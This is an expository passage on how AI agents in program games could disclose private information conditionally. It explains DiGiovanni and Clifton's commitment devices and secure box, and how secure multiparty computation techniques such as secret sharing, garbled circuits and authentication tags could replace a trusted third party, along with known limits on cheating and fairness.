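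DiGiovanni and Clifton also give an example in which conditional disclosure helps even though nobody has a weak point to hide. Two firms bid for a prize, and the higher bidder wins, but both pay their bids. Each firm's valuation is private and equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The firms can prove their valuations to each other, but in one equilibrium neither does, and a firm with valuation s bids s²/2. A firm with a valuation of 0.8 then bids 0.32, wins with probability 0.8, and gets 0.64 − 0.32 = 0.32 on average. With conditional disclosure, the firms can agree that the one with the lower valuation bids nothing and the other bids a token amount. The same firm then averages almost 0.64. The firms must still prove their valuations under this agreement, since a firm with a valuation of 0.3 would otherwise claim 0.9.

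### Can the players prove their types?

In the model, a player may stay silent but can't disclose a false type. This is a reasonable simplification for an army, because inspectors can count tanks. But only a car buyer knows the most they would pay. If the buyer submits a program that contains the number 9,400, reading the program doesn't reveal whether that is their real limit. No protocol for computing on private inputs can verify that an input is true.

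Other agents might be able to read an AI system's objectives more easily than the car buyer's if those objectives are part of the system's parameters, but this would require far better methods for interpreting neural networks than exist today. Reading them also wouldn't help when the system bargains for a human owner, because the system knows only what the owner has told it.

Small errors in verification can spoil an agreement. If a weak country 2 always tries to pass as strong and succeeds with probability f, and country 1 gives it 0.65 when it succeeds and 0.2 when it fails, then the agreement that gave country 1 an average of 0.71 now gives it 0.71 − 0.36f. That is more than the 0.68 country 1 gets without any agreement only if f is below one in twelve.

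Genuine evidence can also mislead. Country 2 could show the inspectors its best brigade and say nothing about the rest. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, model a sender who publicly commits to one experiment, then privately runs more and chooses which results to show. The sender can never do as well as one who could commit to showing everything, provided that the sender could gain by being selective and the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many extra experiments the sender can run. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this problem by assuming that players can disclose their exact type and that the others can tell when they have.

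Carnegie and Carson argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* that international organizations can ease the dilemmas states face over disclosing sensitive information. Where one was available to inspect the army and report only its strength, the countries could disclose part of the information instead of all or nothing, and they would no longer need devices that disclose conditionally.

### Disclosure between programs that simulate each other

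The devices in the folk theorem recognise only exact copies of the agreed device, so they are as brittle as Tennenholtz's copy-matching program. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also built a program that responds to how other programs behave. It extends Oesterheld's program, which usually simulates its opponent and copies its behaviour, but sometimes cooperates without simulating so that the chain of simulations ends.

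The new program has to answer two kinds of query: what it would do, and to whom it would disclose. Leaving out some details, it works like this:

1. To choose an action, ask whether all the other programs disclose. If any of them doesn't, punish.
2. If they all disclose, ask what actions they would take. Play the agreed action if they all do, and otherwise punish.
3. To decide on disclosure, disclose to players who disclose in return and whose actions fit the agreement. Punishing a deviator counts as fitting it.
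4. With a small probability e, disclose outright, or play the agreed action without asking what the others would do.

A program needs everyone's types to play its part of a plan that depends on them. So even before it cooperates outright, it requests the other programs' types. Sometimes when it does this, it stops a program as soon as that program tries to call another one. This guarantees that the process ends, but the program will occasionally punish another that would have cooperated.

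As in the later work by Cooper and colleagues, all runs at the same depth of simulation share a random number. Here the programs use it to decide whether to skip their checks. If the numbers at two successive depths both fall below e, every run at those depths stops, and this is certain to happen eventually. The programs can read the random numbers but not the depth, so they can't use the depth to tell a simulation from the real game.

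At e = 0.01, the first such pair comes after about 10,100 levels on average. In a two-player game, most runs start two more, so the number of runs roughly doubles with each level. Whoever runs the programs could finish only by saving the answers at each level and reusing them. With two programs and two kinds of answer, there are four answers to save per level, which is manageable.

The program can be exploited slightly. Let u be the highest payoff that anyone can get in the game. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that no player can gain more than

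u((1 − e)⁻² − 1)

on average by submitting a different program. For u = 10 and e = 0.01 this is about 0.2. To see where the bound comes from, note that a deviation can escape punishment only if one of the first two random numbers falls below e. The chance of this is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, and the deviator gets at most 10 when it happens. Reducing e to 0.001 lowers the bound to about 0.02, but raises the average depth to about a million levels.

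The bound limits what a deviator gains, but the other players may care more about what they reveal. With probability e, the program discloses its owner's type without checking anything, so a deviator can learn the type even if it is then punished. At e = 0.01, the chance of this is at least 1% in each encounter. If country 2 used the program in a hundred separate encounters with deviators, the chance of revealing its weak point at least once would be at least 63%. The exact-match devices never disclose the type to a deviator, so players with a valuable secret may prefer them even though they are brittle.

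### The secure box

A player who shows others its source code to prove a commitment may also reveal its type, even if the program would not have disclosed it. One of the two remedies DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest is a modular design, in which players expose the code for their strategy but keep the code that holds their private information separate.

The other is for AI agents to place copies of themselves in a "secure box". The copies can read each other's full code, including their commitment devices, but can't act outside the box. They then report to the original agents the actions the devices select and the types they disclose. If a copy tries to transmit something that another agent's device does not disclose, the box deletes its contents.

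DiGiovanni and Clifton write that this requires no mediator or arbitrator, because the agents and their copies make all the strategic decisions and the box only provides security. But the agents still have to trust the box, which makes it a trusted third party with no discretion.

Deleting the box's contents would not by itself keep every secret. Country 2's weak point is in one of two places, so a single bit is enough to reveal it. Before the meeting, country 1 could instruct its copy to attempt a forbidden transmission if the weak point is in the first place and to comply if it is in the second. The box would block the message, but country 1 would learn the location from whether the box deleted its contents. A safer box would compare the commitment devices first and admit the private information only if they matched. This again requires a modular design, so that the agents can separate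 their commitments from their secrets.

A related proposal is to let the other side see the secret and then forget it. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, imagine a pill that erases chosen memories and leaves proof of the erasure. In their version of the war problem, each country sends a general to inspect the other's weapons. The generals negotiate based on what they saw, then forget it, so they can't use it in a later attack. People can't do this, but Schlegel and Sun point out that a language model could inspect the information in a separate instance whose memory the operator then deletes, with protected hardware to enforce the deletion. The generals' agreement would still reveal something. If country 1's general conceded 0.6, country 1 can infer that the other army is strong, though not where its weak point is.

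DiGiovanni and Clifton do not specify how to build the box. They point to work on applying MPC to machine learning and on smart contracts that keep their data private, either of which might provide some of the box's functions. Like the general public, the original agents would then be unable to see the code that the copies share with one another.

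## Replacing the third party with a cryptographic protocol

The secure box that DiGiovanni and Clifton propose still needs someone to run it. With secure multiparty computation (MPC), the agents run it themselves by exchanging messages, and each ends up with the output that a trusted third party would have given it. In *An Introduction to Multi-Party Computation*, Keller (2025) compares MPC to a "magic black box" between the parties. They can put values into it and agree on what to compute and which results to take out, but they can't look inside.

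Andrew Yao introduced the idea of secure multi-party computation (MPC) in the early 1980s with a puzzle about two millionaires who want to find out which is richer without revealing anything else about their wealth. For the next twenty years it was mainly of theoretical interest. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) dates the first notable general-purpose implementation to 2004 and reports that MPC had since become more than 100,000 times faster.

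### Comparing a protocol with the ideal third party

Defining what it means for an attacker to learn nothing is surprisingly hard. Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, uses an encrypted message to explain why. An eavesdropper may already know that the message is in English, so a definition can't require them to know nothing about it, only to know no more than someone who never saw the encrypted text.

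Cryptographers define the security of MPC in the same way, by comparing two worlds. The parties have the ideal third party in the ideal world and only the protocol in the real world. The protocol is secure if, for any attacker in the real world, an attacker who controls the same parties in the ideal world could achieve the same result.

Dodis and Rabin give a formal version. Let f be the function the parties want to compute, π the protocol, and t the list of inputs. For every real attacker A there must be an ideal attacker A′ such that, for every t,

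REAL(A, π, t) ≈ IDEAL(A′, f, t).

Each side is a probability distribution over everything the attacker ends up with and the honest parties' outputs. A protocol that kept every secret but told Ana the wrong result would fail the test, because her output would differ between the two worlds. The sign ≈ means no feasible computation can tell the two distributions apart, except with a tiny probability. For attacks that rely on a lucky guess during the protocol, Evans and colleagues give 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, as a typical limit on the chance of success.

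Evans and colleagues point out that if one instead listed everything an attacker must not be able to do, it would never be obvious when the list was complete.

Cryptographers call the ideal attacker a simulator, because in the usual proof it fakes the real protocol's messages. Suppose someone who knows only Ben's input and output can produce messages that Ben can't distinguish from genuine ones. Then Ben can't have learned anything from the genuine messages beyond his input and output, since he could have made the fakes himself.

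How hard it is to pass this test depends on the attacker. A semi-honest attacker follows the protocol but tries to infer secrets from the messages it receives, while a malicious one may do anything. A malicious attacker's input is unclear because it can ignore the input it started with and send whatever it likes. The simulator therefore has to work out an "effective" input from the attacker's behaviour, one that would have had the same effect if given to the ideal third party. In Lindell's ideal world for two parties, the attacker can also see its own output and then stop the other party from getting theirs, because protocols can't prevent this in general.

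This definition matters for the equilibria in the previous two sections, which all assume an ideal third party. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* shows that if a protocol faithfully represents an abstract game, every Nash equilibrium of that game has a counterpart among players with limited computing power who use the protocol. One can therefore study the incentives in the abstract game and handle the cryptography in a separate proof. A real protocol can fail to represent the game faithfully if, for example, an attacker can stop early.

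### Adding numbers that nobody can see

Many MPC protocols start with secret sharing, which splits a value into pieces called shares. Someone who holds too few shares learns nothing about the value. Suppose the buyer and seller of the used car want to compute the midpoint of their limits. They do all arithmetic modulo 100,000, so totals wrap round to zero at 100,000.

The seller's limit is 9,000. The seller picks a random number, 47,000, sends it to the buyer, and keeps 62,000. The two shares add up to 109,000, which wraps round at 100,000 to give 9,000. The buyer sees only the 47,000, which is equally likely whatever the seller's limit is. The buyer, whose limit is 10,000, does the same, sending the seller a random 35,000 and keeping 75,000.

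Each of them now adds up the two shares they hold, which takes no further messages. The seller gets 62,000 + 35,000 = 97,000, and the buyer gets 47,000 + 75,000 = 122,000, which wraps round to 22,000. They then announce these totals, which add up to 119,000 and wrap round to 19,000. Half of that is the midpoint, 9,500.

Adi Shamir's 1979 version of secret sharing still works if some parties go missing. In the simplest case, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each party gets a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line, while a single point is consistent with every possible secret. A curve of higher degree raises the number of points needed.

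Evans and colleagues describe an auction of production contracts among Danish sugar beet farmers as the first commercial use of MPC. The farmers felt that their bids revealed their costs, and didn't want to show the bids to Danisco, Denmark's only sugar beet processor. Danisco, the farmers' association and a group of researchers therefore ran the auction as a three-party computation.

### Two agents and one AND gate

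Multiplying shared values is harder than adding them. If Ana and Ben each hold one share of x and one of y, the product (x_A + x_B)(y_A + y_B) contains terms such as x_A·y_B, and neither party knows both factors. Donald Beaver solved this problem in 1992 using random numbers that the parties prepare in advance.

Suppose Ana enters a bit x and Ben enters a bit y, where 1 means "I cooperate if you do" and 0 means "I don't". The result should be 1 only if both enter 1. This function is called AND, and for single bits it is the same as the product xy. The arithmetic is now modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0, and subtracting is the same as adding.

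1. Before they choose their bits, Ana and Ben obtain shares of two random bits a and b, and of their product c = ab. Neither of them knows a, b or c.
2. Ana splits her bit x into two shares and Ben does the same with his bit y.
3. Each adds their shares of x and a to get a share of d = x + a, and their shares of y and b to get a share of e = y + b. They announce these shares, so both now know d and e.
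4. Each computes a share of the product from d, e and their shares of a, b and c.

The last step works because x = d + a and y = e + b, so

xy = (d + a)(e + b) = de + db + ea + c.

Ana and Ben both know d and e, so each can multiply their own shares of b and a by them without any messages. Only one of them should add de, or it would cancel out. Here Ana does it. If both enter 1, the numbers might be:

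| | Value | Ana's share | Ben's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's bit x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben's bit y | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Random bit a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Random bit b | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Product c = ab | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Announced d = x + a | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Announced e = y + b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Result xy | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Ana's share of the result is de + d·1 + e·1 + 1 = 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 0. Ben's is d·1 + e·0 + 1 = 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. They announce these shares, add them, and get 1.

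Announcing d and e doesn't reveal the bits, because a and b hide them. Since a is random and Ben doesn't know it, d is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever Ana entered. But Ana and Ben can use each triple only once. If Ana used the same a to hide a second bit, the two announced values would add up to the sum of her two bits, and Ben would know whether the bits were equal.

An agent that enters 0 always gets 0, so it learns nothing about the other's bit, while an agent that enters 1 learns the other's bit. The same would be true with an ideal third party.

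For semi-honest parties, we can build the simulator to check that the protocol reveals nothing else. Ana receives seven bits: her three shares of the triple, her share of Ben's bit, his shares of d and e, and his share of the result. To her, the first six are independent coin flips, whatever she and Ben entered. The seventh is the bit that, added to her own share of the result, gives the result. Someone who knew only Ana's bit and the result could therefore flip six coins, work out the seventh bit, and produce a record as likely as a real one. If Ana entered 0, this record would be the same whether Ben entered 0 or 1.

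Ben may still enter 1 only to find out whether Ana would cooperate, and then defect. He can't do this if a result of 1 makes both agents cooperate automatically. The AND gate then serves as Monderer and Tennenholtz's mediator, and entering 1 means delegating to it.

Ana and Ben also need a way to get the triple. A dealer could supply it, which would add another third party, but the dealer would never see their bits. Or they could make the triple themselves with oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a sender offers two messages and the receiver chooses one to receive. The sender doesn't learn which message the receiver chose, and the receiver learns nothing about the other message.

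To make a triple, Ana and Ben each pick random shares of a and b. The product ab contains the term a_A·b_B, where Ana knows the first factor and Ben the second. Ana picks a random bit r and offers the messages r and r + a_A. Ben takes the first if b_B is 0 and the second if it is 1, so he gets r + a_A·b_B. Ana keeps r, so the two now hold shares of the term. They do the same for a_B·b_A with the roles reversed. Joe Kilian proved in 1988 that oblivious transfer is enough to build MPC for any function without further assumptions.

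### From one gate to whole programs

Any computation of fixed size on bits can be broken down into additions, multiplications (AND gates) and NOT gates, which turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. For a NOT gate, one party flips its share. To check whether the car buyer's number is at least as high as the seller's, a circuit needs one AND gate per binary digit, so 14 are enough for prices up to 16,383. The parties work through the circuit gate by gate and combine their shares only for the final output.

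So far everyone knows which function they are computing. Ana may want to keep her program secret too, since her code could reveal the least she would accept. She can do this by treating the program as one more private input. A universal circuit is a fixed, public circuit that can imitate any other circuit up to a certain size. It takes a description p of a circuit C and an input x, and produces

UC(p, x) = C(x).

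Alhassan, Günther and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Scalable Universal Circuits*, compare this to a universal Turing machine, which runs any program written on its tape.

A universal circuit consists mostly of programmable gates and switches. A programmable gate reads four bits of the description, one for each combination of its two inputs, and outputs the bit for the combination it receives. The bits 0001 make it an AND gate, and 0110 make it an addition gate. A switch either swaps the values on two wires or leaves them in place, depending on a control bit s from the description. If the wires carry u and v, the switch computes w = s(u + v) and outputs u + w and v + w, which swaps the values when s = 1 and leaves them unchanged when s = 0. This takes one multiplication and three additions.

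The universal circuit is public and the program's description is an ordinary private input, so the parties can run the circuit with any MPC protocol, and the computation is as secure as that protocol. The other parties learn only an upper limit on the program's size. *Raziel* (2018) describes this as a way to keep a smart contract's code secret.

Secrecy makes the computation larger. *Pushing the Limits of Valiant's Universal Circuits*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues, gives a design that needs about 3n log₂ n AND gates to imitate a circuit of size n, and about 12n log₂ n gates in total. A program of size 1,000 therefore needs about 30,000 AND gates, and one of size a million needs about 60 million. The logarithm is unavoidable because a description of the circuit has to specify which of n possible places each gate's inputs come from. Each input takes about log₂ n bits to specify, and the universal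 circuit has to read them all. Liu and colleagues also prove that no circuit built within their framework can use fewer than about 2.95n log₂ n AND gates, so the same approach can't be improved much further.

Other methods for hiding a function avoid the logarithm by using homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data. *TETRIS* (2024) cites results in which this approach needed less communication than universal circuits at every size, and less computation for a few thousand gates or more. But Alhassan and colleagues point out that universal circuits are easier to combine with public computations, which Ana and Ben will need to check each other's programs.

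If everyone knows the text of the agreed program, as with the exact-match devices of DiGiovanni and Clifton, the parties can build it into the public circuit instead of using a universal circuit. Each party then enters only its type and one bit indicating whether it accepts the program. Universal circuits are useful when the programs differ or when their text contains something secret.

### Letting the programs see each other

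In a program game, Ana's program has to take Ben's as input. But a large circuit takes more bits to describe than it has gates and inputs, so a submitted circuit of the maximum size can't read a full description of another circuit of that size.

The easiest solution is to put the comparison into the public part. A circuit can test whether two descriptions are identical by XORing them bit by bit and checking that every result is 0, which takes slightly less than one AND gate per bit. The submitted programs then receive only the answer. Alternatively, the parties can write their programs as instructions for a simple processor. A short program with a loop can then read a long text, and the public circuit contains one copy of the processor for each step.

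The parties run the program as a circuit, which has no loops, and they evaluate every gate in it, so they have to fix the running time in advance. A program that hasn't finished by the last step gets a default result, such as "defect". This removes one of the leaks that a third party would have to guard against, because the running time no longer depends on anything secret. But every run takes as long as the slowest one they allow for.

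This can add a lot for Oesterheld's simulating programs. In the example with e = 0.1, the chain of simulations rarely exceeds 50 programs. If Ana and Ben allow for 50 runs of programs of size 1,000, they need about 50 × 30,000 = 1.5 million AND gates, and they have to evaluate all of them even when the first program cooperates immediately.

### An output gate

A public circuit can also withhold the results unless every program approves of the others. Suppose program i produces a result r_i and a condition bit v_i, which is 1 if the other submitted programs meet its condition. The public circuit multiplies all the condition bits together,

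v = v₁ × v₂ × … × v_n,

and releases v × r_i, bit by bit, instead of r_i. If every condition holds, v is 1 and the results come out unchanged. If even one fails, everyone gets a row of zeros. With two programs and 100 bits of results, this takes only 101 more AND gates.

Ana's condition might be that Ben has submitted the agreed program. If he submits another one, the gate stays shut and he learns nothing about her type, even if his program could work it out inside the computation. As in the AND example, a party that makes its own condition fail always gets zeros. The gate uses cryptography to do what DiGiovanni and Clifton's box was meant to do by deleting its contents.

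The conditions should depend only on the submitted programs and not on anyone's type, because otherwise the gate would have the same leak as the box.

A single gate is not enough with three or more players. If Ben deviates from the folk theorem's agreement, Ana's and Carla's programs should still disclose their types to each other so that they can punish him. The public circuit can use a separate gate for each pair of sender and recipient, so that Ana's type passes into Carla's program if Carla submitted the agreed one, whatever Ben did.

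The protection a gate provides depends on which conditions it can check. Comparing Ben's program with an agreed text is easy, but deciding whether an unfamiliar program will misuse what it receives may be infeasible, even when Ana's program can read all of its code.

### Garbled circuits and homomorphic encryption

When the parties compute on shares, they have to exchange messages for each layer of AND gates that depends on the one before. If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, they wait 50 seconds for a circuit with 1,000 such layers. This is a particular problem for submitted programs, because the depth of a compact universal circuit can grow in proportion to the size of the program it simulates.

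Yao's own method for two parties, the garbled circuit, needs only a few messages however deep the circuit is. One party encrypts the whole circuit and the other evaluates it. For the AND gate, it works like this:

1. Ana picks two random keys for each of the gate's three wires. One key stands for 0 and the other for 1.
2. For each of the four combinations of input bits, she takes the output key that stands for the right answer and encrypts it with the two matching input keys. She puts the four encrypted entries in a random order and sends them to Ben.
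3. She also sends the key for her own bit. To Ben it is a random string, so he can't tell which bit it stands for.
4. Ben gets the key for his bit by oblivious transfer, so Ana doesn't learn the bit and he doesn't get the other key.
5. With these two keys, Ben can decrypt exactly one entry, which contains an output key. Ana has given him a list that translates output keys into bits, and he tells her the result.

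In a larger circuit, the output key of one gate is an input key of the next, and Ana supplies the list only for the final outputs. Ben works through the circuit without knowing what any of the intermediate keys stand for.

The disadvantage is the amount of data required. Later improvements have cut the four entries to two and eliminated the data needed for additions, but each AND gate still takes 32 bytes with 128-bit keys. The universal circuit for a program of size 1,000 therefore takes about a megabyte.

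Homomorphic encryption reduces the communication further. In a threshold version, the parties jointly create a public key, and each holds only a share of the matching secret key, because a party with the whole key could read everyone's inputs. Everyone encrypts their input with the public key, and one party runs the circuit on the encrypted data. Enough of them then use their shares to decrypt the result, and refuse to decrypt anything else.

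Craig Gentry proposed the first fully homomorphic encryption scheme, which allows unlimited addition and multiplication on encrypted data, in 2009, more than 30 years after Ron Rivest and others suggested the idea. Fully homomorphic encryption needs far more computation than the other methods. Evans and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the best implementations were thousands of times slower than MPC in typical settings, though that figure is now old.

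### Catching parties that send false messages

The protocols described so far protect against semi-honest parties, but a malicious party can easily break the AND example. Suppose Ben enters 1 as before, but Ana enters 0, which she splits into the shares 1 and 1. The other shares are the same as in the table. Ben's true share of d is now 1 + 0 = 1, but he announces 0. Both then compute with d = 0 instead of d = 1, and everything else follows as it did when Ana entered 1. The result is 1, which wrongly indicates that both have agreed to cooperate. Ben could not change Ana's 0 into a 1 if an ideal third party computed the result.

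The usual remedy for protocols based on shares is a message authentication code, a tag that proves a share is genuine. Ana holds a long random string Δ, which she uses for all of Ben's shares, and a fresh random string K for each one. Ben holds his share s and the tag

m = K + sΔ,

where the addition is modulo 2 in each position. The tag is therefore K if his share is 0, and K + Δ if it is 1. When Ben announces a share, he has to send its tag too, and Ana checks it. To pass off a 1 as a 0, he would have to add Δ to the tag, but he has never seen Δ. If it is 128 bits long, a guess succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸.

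Tags add up like shares. Ben's tag for his share of d is the sum of his tags for his shares of x and a, and Ana can check it with the sum of the two strings K. So Ana and Ben need tags only for the random bits they prepare in advance. To enter his bit y, Ben takes a prepared bit r that only he knows and announces y + r. Both can then turn their shares of r into shares of y, and the tags still match.

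Ana's shares carry tags that Ben can check in the same way. With many parties, each share would need a tag for every other party. A later method, SPDZ, avoids this by splitting a single Δ among all the parties, so the amount each party stores doesn't grow with the number of parties.

In a garbled circuit protocol where Ana prepares the circuit and Ben evaluates it, Ben can do little harm, but Ana could encrypt a different circuit, such as one that outputs Ben's secret. She could also corrupt only the entries that Ben will decrypt if his bit is 1. If he then reports an error, she learns that it is 1. One defence is for Ana to prepare many copies of the circuit. Ben picks some at random and has her reveal how she made them. If those are correct, they use the rest.

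A more general method uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed in 1987 how to use them to protect any semi-honest protocol against malicious parties:

1. Each party seals its input and a random string in a cryptographic envelope.
2. The other party sends it a second random string, and it uses the sum of the two as its source of randomness. Neither party can then choose its own random numbers.
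3. With every message, the sender proves that this is exactly what the protocol prescribes, given the sealed contents and the messages so far.
4. If a proof fails, the honest party stops.

These proofs are usually too slow in practice, because the parties have to express each step of the protocol itself as a circuit. Tags require much less computation. Evans and colleagues report that a 2017 protocol, which combines tags with garbled circuits, evaluated more than 800,000 AND gates per second over a fast local network. At that speed, the 1.5 million gates for Oesterheld's programs would take about two seconds. The 2017 protocol also encrypted a block of data with AES, a standard cipher, in 16.6 milliseconds, while the fastest protocol for semi-honest parties in 2010 needed 3.3 seconds.

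Protection against malicious parties still adds much more overhead than ordinary computing. De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) found that high overhead, especially for this kind of protection, continues to limit the use of MPC. Tags and proofs don't prevent strategic deviations, so Ana still needs the output gate in case Ben submits a different program.

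## What the guarantees assume

Tags and proofs let Ana and Ben catch each other sending false messages, but a party that catches a cheat may have no choice but to stop the protocol. Whether the honest parties can finish without the cheat depends on how many of them there are and how they communicate. Cryptographers worked out most of these limits between 1987 and 1989.

### How many parties may cheat

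Suppose four parties have used Shamir's secret sharing, so each holds one point on the straight line that determines the secret. They all announce their points, but one party announces a false one. Only the three true points are all on one line, so everyone can tell which point to ignore. With three parties, there are only two true points, and any two points determine a line, so nobody can tell which pair is right.

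The parties need at least 3t + 1 points to correct t false ones on a curve of degree t. *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, 1988) uses this to compute any function securely as long as fewer than a third of the parties are malicious. Its protocol never makes an error and works even against attackers with unlimited computing power. *Multiparty Unconditionally Secure Protocols* (Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård, 1988) reaches the same limit by a different method that has a tiny chance of error.

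A year later, Rabin and Ben-Or, in *Verifiable Secret Sharing and Multiparty Protocols with Honest Majority*, raised the limit to one half by making false shares recognisable. Whoever gives Ana a share s also gives her a random number y, and gives Ben two numbers b and c, where

c = s + by.

When Ana announces s, she also sends Ben y, and he checks the sum. Because she doesn't know b, she could pass off a different share only by guessing the one value of y that fits it. Once the parties can discard false points, two true points out of three are enough to find the line.

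This method also needs a broadcast channel, which guarantees that everyone receives the same message. Without one, a cheater could tell Ana one thing and Ben another, and if a third or more of the parties cheated this way, they could keep the honest parties from agreeing on what happened.

Guaranteeing a result becomes even harder once half the parties can be corrupted. When a secret is shared among n parties, any t corrupted parties must learn nothing about it from their shares, while the other n − t must be able to recover it if the corrupted parties stop responding. So n − t must be greater than t, which means fewer than half the parties can be corrupted.

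For Ana and Ben, "fewer than half" means that neither of them cheats. Even if both are only semi-honest, they can't compute AND without a limit on each other's computing power. To see why, take any possible conversation between them. Its probability is a(x)·b(y), where a(x) comes from Ana's choices when she enters x, and b(y) from Ben's when he enters y. If Ana enters 0, she must not learn y, so a(0)b(0) = a(0)b(1). By the same argument for Ben, a(0)b(0) = a(1)b(0). For any conversation that can happen when both enter 0, it follows that a(0) = a(1) and b(0) = b(1), and therefore

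a(1)b(1) = a(0)b(0).

The conversation would be just as likely if both entered 1, so it couldn't tell them which result is right.

Two parties must therefore rely on a computational assumption. *How to Play Any Mental Game* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1987) assumes that trapdoor functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret key. Its protocol tolerates any number of semi-honest parties, but malicious parties only if they are fewer than half. If one party stops, the others reconstruct its input and carry on.

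The parties can tolerate more cheaters if they give up the guarantee of a result. Dodis and Rabin list protocols that stay correct and private even if all parties but one are malicious. Donald Beaver similarly writes in his thesis, *Security, Fault-Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems*, that a cheating majority can withdraw but can't make honest parties accept wrong values.

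| Source | Malicious parties tolerated, out of n | What the parties need | What honest parties get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldreich and colleagues | Fewer than n/2 (any number if semi-honest) | Trapdoor functions | The result |
| Later protocols listed by Dodis and Rabin | Up to n − 1 | A computational assumption, secure channels, broadcast | The correct result or none, since cheats can stop early |
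| Ben-Or and colleagues | Fewer than n/3 (n/2 if semi-honest) | Secure channels | The result, with no chance of error |
| Chaum and colleagues | Fewer than n/3 | Secure channels | The result, with a tiny chance of error |
| Rabin and Ben-Or | Fewer than n/2 | Secure channels, broadcast | The result, with a tiny chance of error |

The protocol of Goldreich and colleagues guarantees a result by letting any majority of the parties work out any party's private input, even against that party's will. The majority can then carry on if a party stops, but it could also work out an honest party's input.

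The guarantees also depend on when the attacker chooses whom to corrupt. Some proofs assume that the attacker chooses before the protocol starts, but a hacker might watch the messages first and then break into the most useful machine. Rabin and Ben-Or meant their protocol to withstand such an attack, but *Efficient Multiparty Computations with Dishonest Minority* found that one of its components did not, and replaced that component.

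### Channels, identities and other protocols

A secure channel hides a message from everyone except the sender and recipient, and proves who sent it. Chaum and colleagues point out that people could make one by handing each other pieces of paper, or by using ordinary encryption with a shared key. Chaum and colleagues also assume that messages arrive on time. Without deadlines, Ana can't tell whether Ben has stopped taking part or his connection is slow.

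Software agents that have never met also need to know who they are talking to. Otherwise Carla could pose as Ben to Ana and as Ana to Ben, and run a separate computation with each. Each computation would be secure, but with the wrong party. The usual solution is a public-key infrastructure, a directory that links each party to a key that others can use to check its signatures.

Signatures also make it harder for a dishonest player to tell others different things, because the recipients can show each other the signed messages. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* gives conditions under which n players with limited computing power can approximately replace a mediator by talking among themselves. If t of them may behave arbitrarily and the rest follow the protocol, they need n > 3t without a public-key infrastructure, but only n > t with one.

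The basic definition of security also assumes that a protocol runs with no other messages in parallel, as Lindell (2021) explains in *Secure Multiparty Computation*. A protocol that is secure in this sense may fail if the parties run several at once. With some encryption schemes, for example, a bidder can turn an encrypted bid of 100 dollars into a valid encrypted bid of 101 without being able to read it. If two auctions ran in parallel, the bidder could copy Ana's encrypted bid from one, alter it this way, and submit it in the other.

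The strongest common definition of security, universal composability, requires a protocol to behave like the ideal third party no matter what other protocols are running at the same time. An agent that negotiates with thousands of others at once would need this guarantee. Meeting the definition makes protocols slower and requires some trusted setup, such as a public random string that none of the parties chose.

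### Stopping after seeing the result

A protocol is fair if all parties get their outputs whenever any of them does. The AND protocol is not fair as it stands. At the end, Ana and Ben announce their shares of the result, and if Ben goes first, Ana can add the shares and learn the result without announcing hers.

A party who learns the result of a protocol first can gain a lot by quitting before the other party learns it. In a game from Kalai and colleagues, if one player fights and the other relinquishes, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both fight, each gets 2. Ana and Ben agree to toss a coin over the network to decide who fights. Ana seals a random bit in a cryptographic envelope, Ben announces a random bit, and Ana opens hers. The sum of the two bits decides the toss. Ana knows the result as soon as Ben announces his bit, so if she has lost, she pretends that her connection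 failed and doesn't open the envelope. Without a result, both fight. Her average payoff rises from 5 to 6, and Ben's falls from 5 to 1.

Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips When Half the Processors are Faulty* that adding rounds to a coin-flipping protocol can reduce the bias a party can cause by quitting early, but never remove it. At every point in the protocol, each party needs a fallback bit to use if the other goes silent. Before they exchange any messages, the two fallback bits are independent, so if both are fair they agree half the time. By the end they must always agree. Some message must therefore make agreement more likely, and a party can bias the result by quitting just before or after it.

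Suppose there are r rounds, and in each one Ana sends a message and Ben replies. Let a_i be Ana's fallback bit just before she sends her i-th message, and b_i Ben's just after he receives it. To push Ben's final bit towards 0 in round i, Ana looks at a_i. If it is 0, she sends the message and then quits, which leaves Ben with b_i. If it is 1, she quits without sending it, which leaves him with b_(i−1). She can push towards 1 in the same way, and Ben has two similar attacks on her. The shifts in probability that these four attacks cause add up to

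Pr(b_i = a_(i+1)) − Pr(b_(i−1) = a_i),

which is exactly how much the chance of agreement rises from one round to the next. Over all r rounds, it rises by 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. That is the total for 4r attacks, so at least one of them must shift the result by 1/(8r) or more. With ten rounds, that is 1.25 percentage points. Cleve's general bound is slightly lower because it also covers fallback bits that are not fair at the start.

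The attacker only runs the honest program and chooses when to quit, so no cryptographic assumption can rule out the attack. The theorem extends to larger groups, because half the parties can act together as Ana and the other half as Ben.

Cleve also described a protocol that takes the majority of r separate tosses. Quitting changes the tally by at most one, so it matters only when the tally is nearly tied, which happens with probability of order 1/√r. Even with 10,000 tosses, the chance of an exact tie is about 0.8%. Beimel, Omri and Orlov report in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority* that the best known protocols had a bias of order 1/√r for more than two decades.

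Ben could instead treat quitting as losing the toss. Ana would then have no reason to quit, but she would also lose if her connection really failed, and something outside the protocol would have to make her give up what was at stake. A deposit that she forfeits if she quits works on the same principle.

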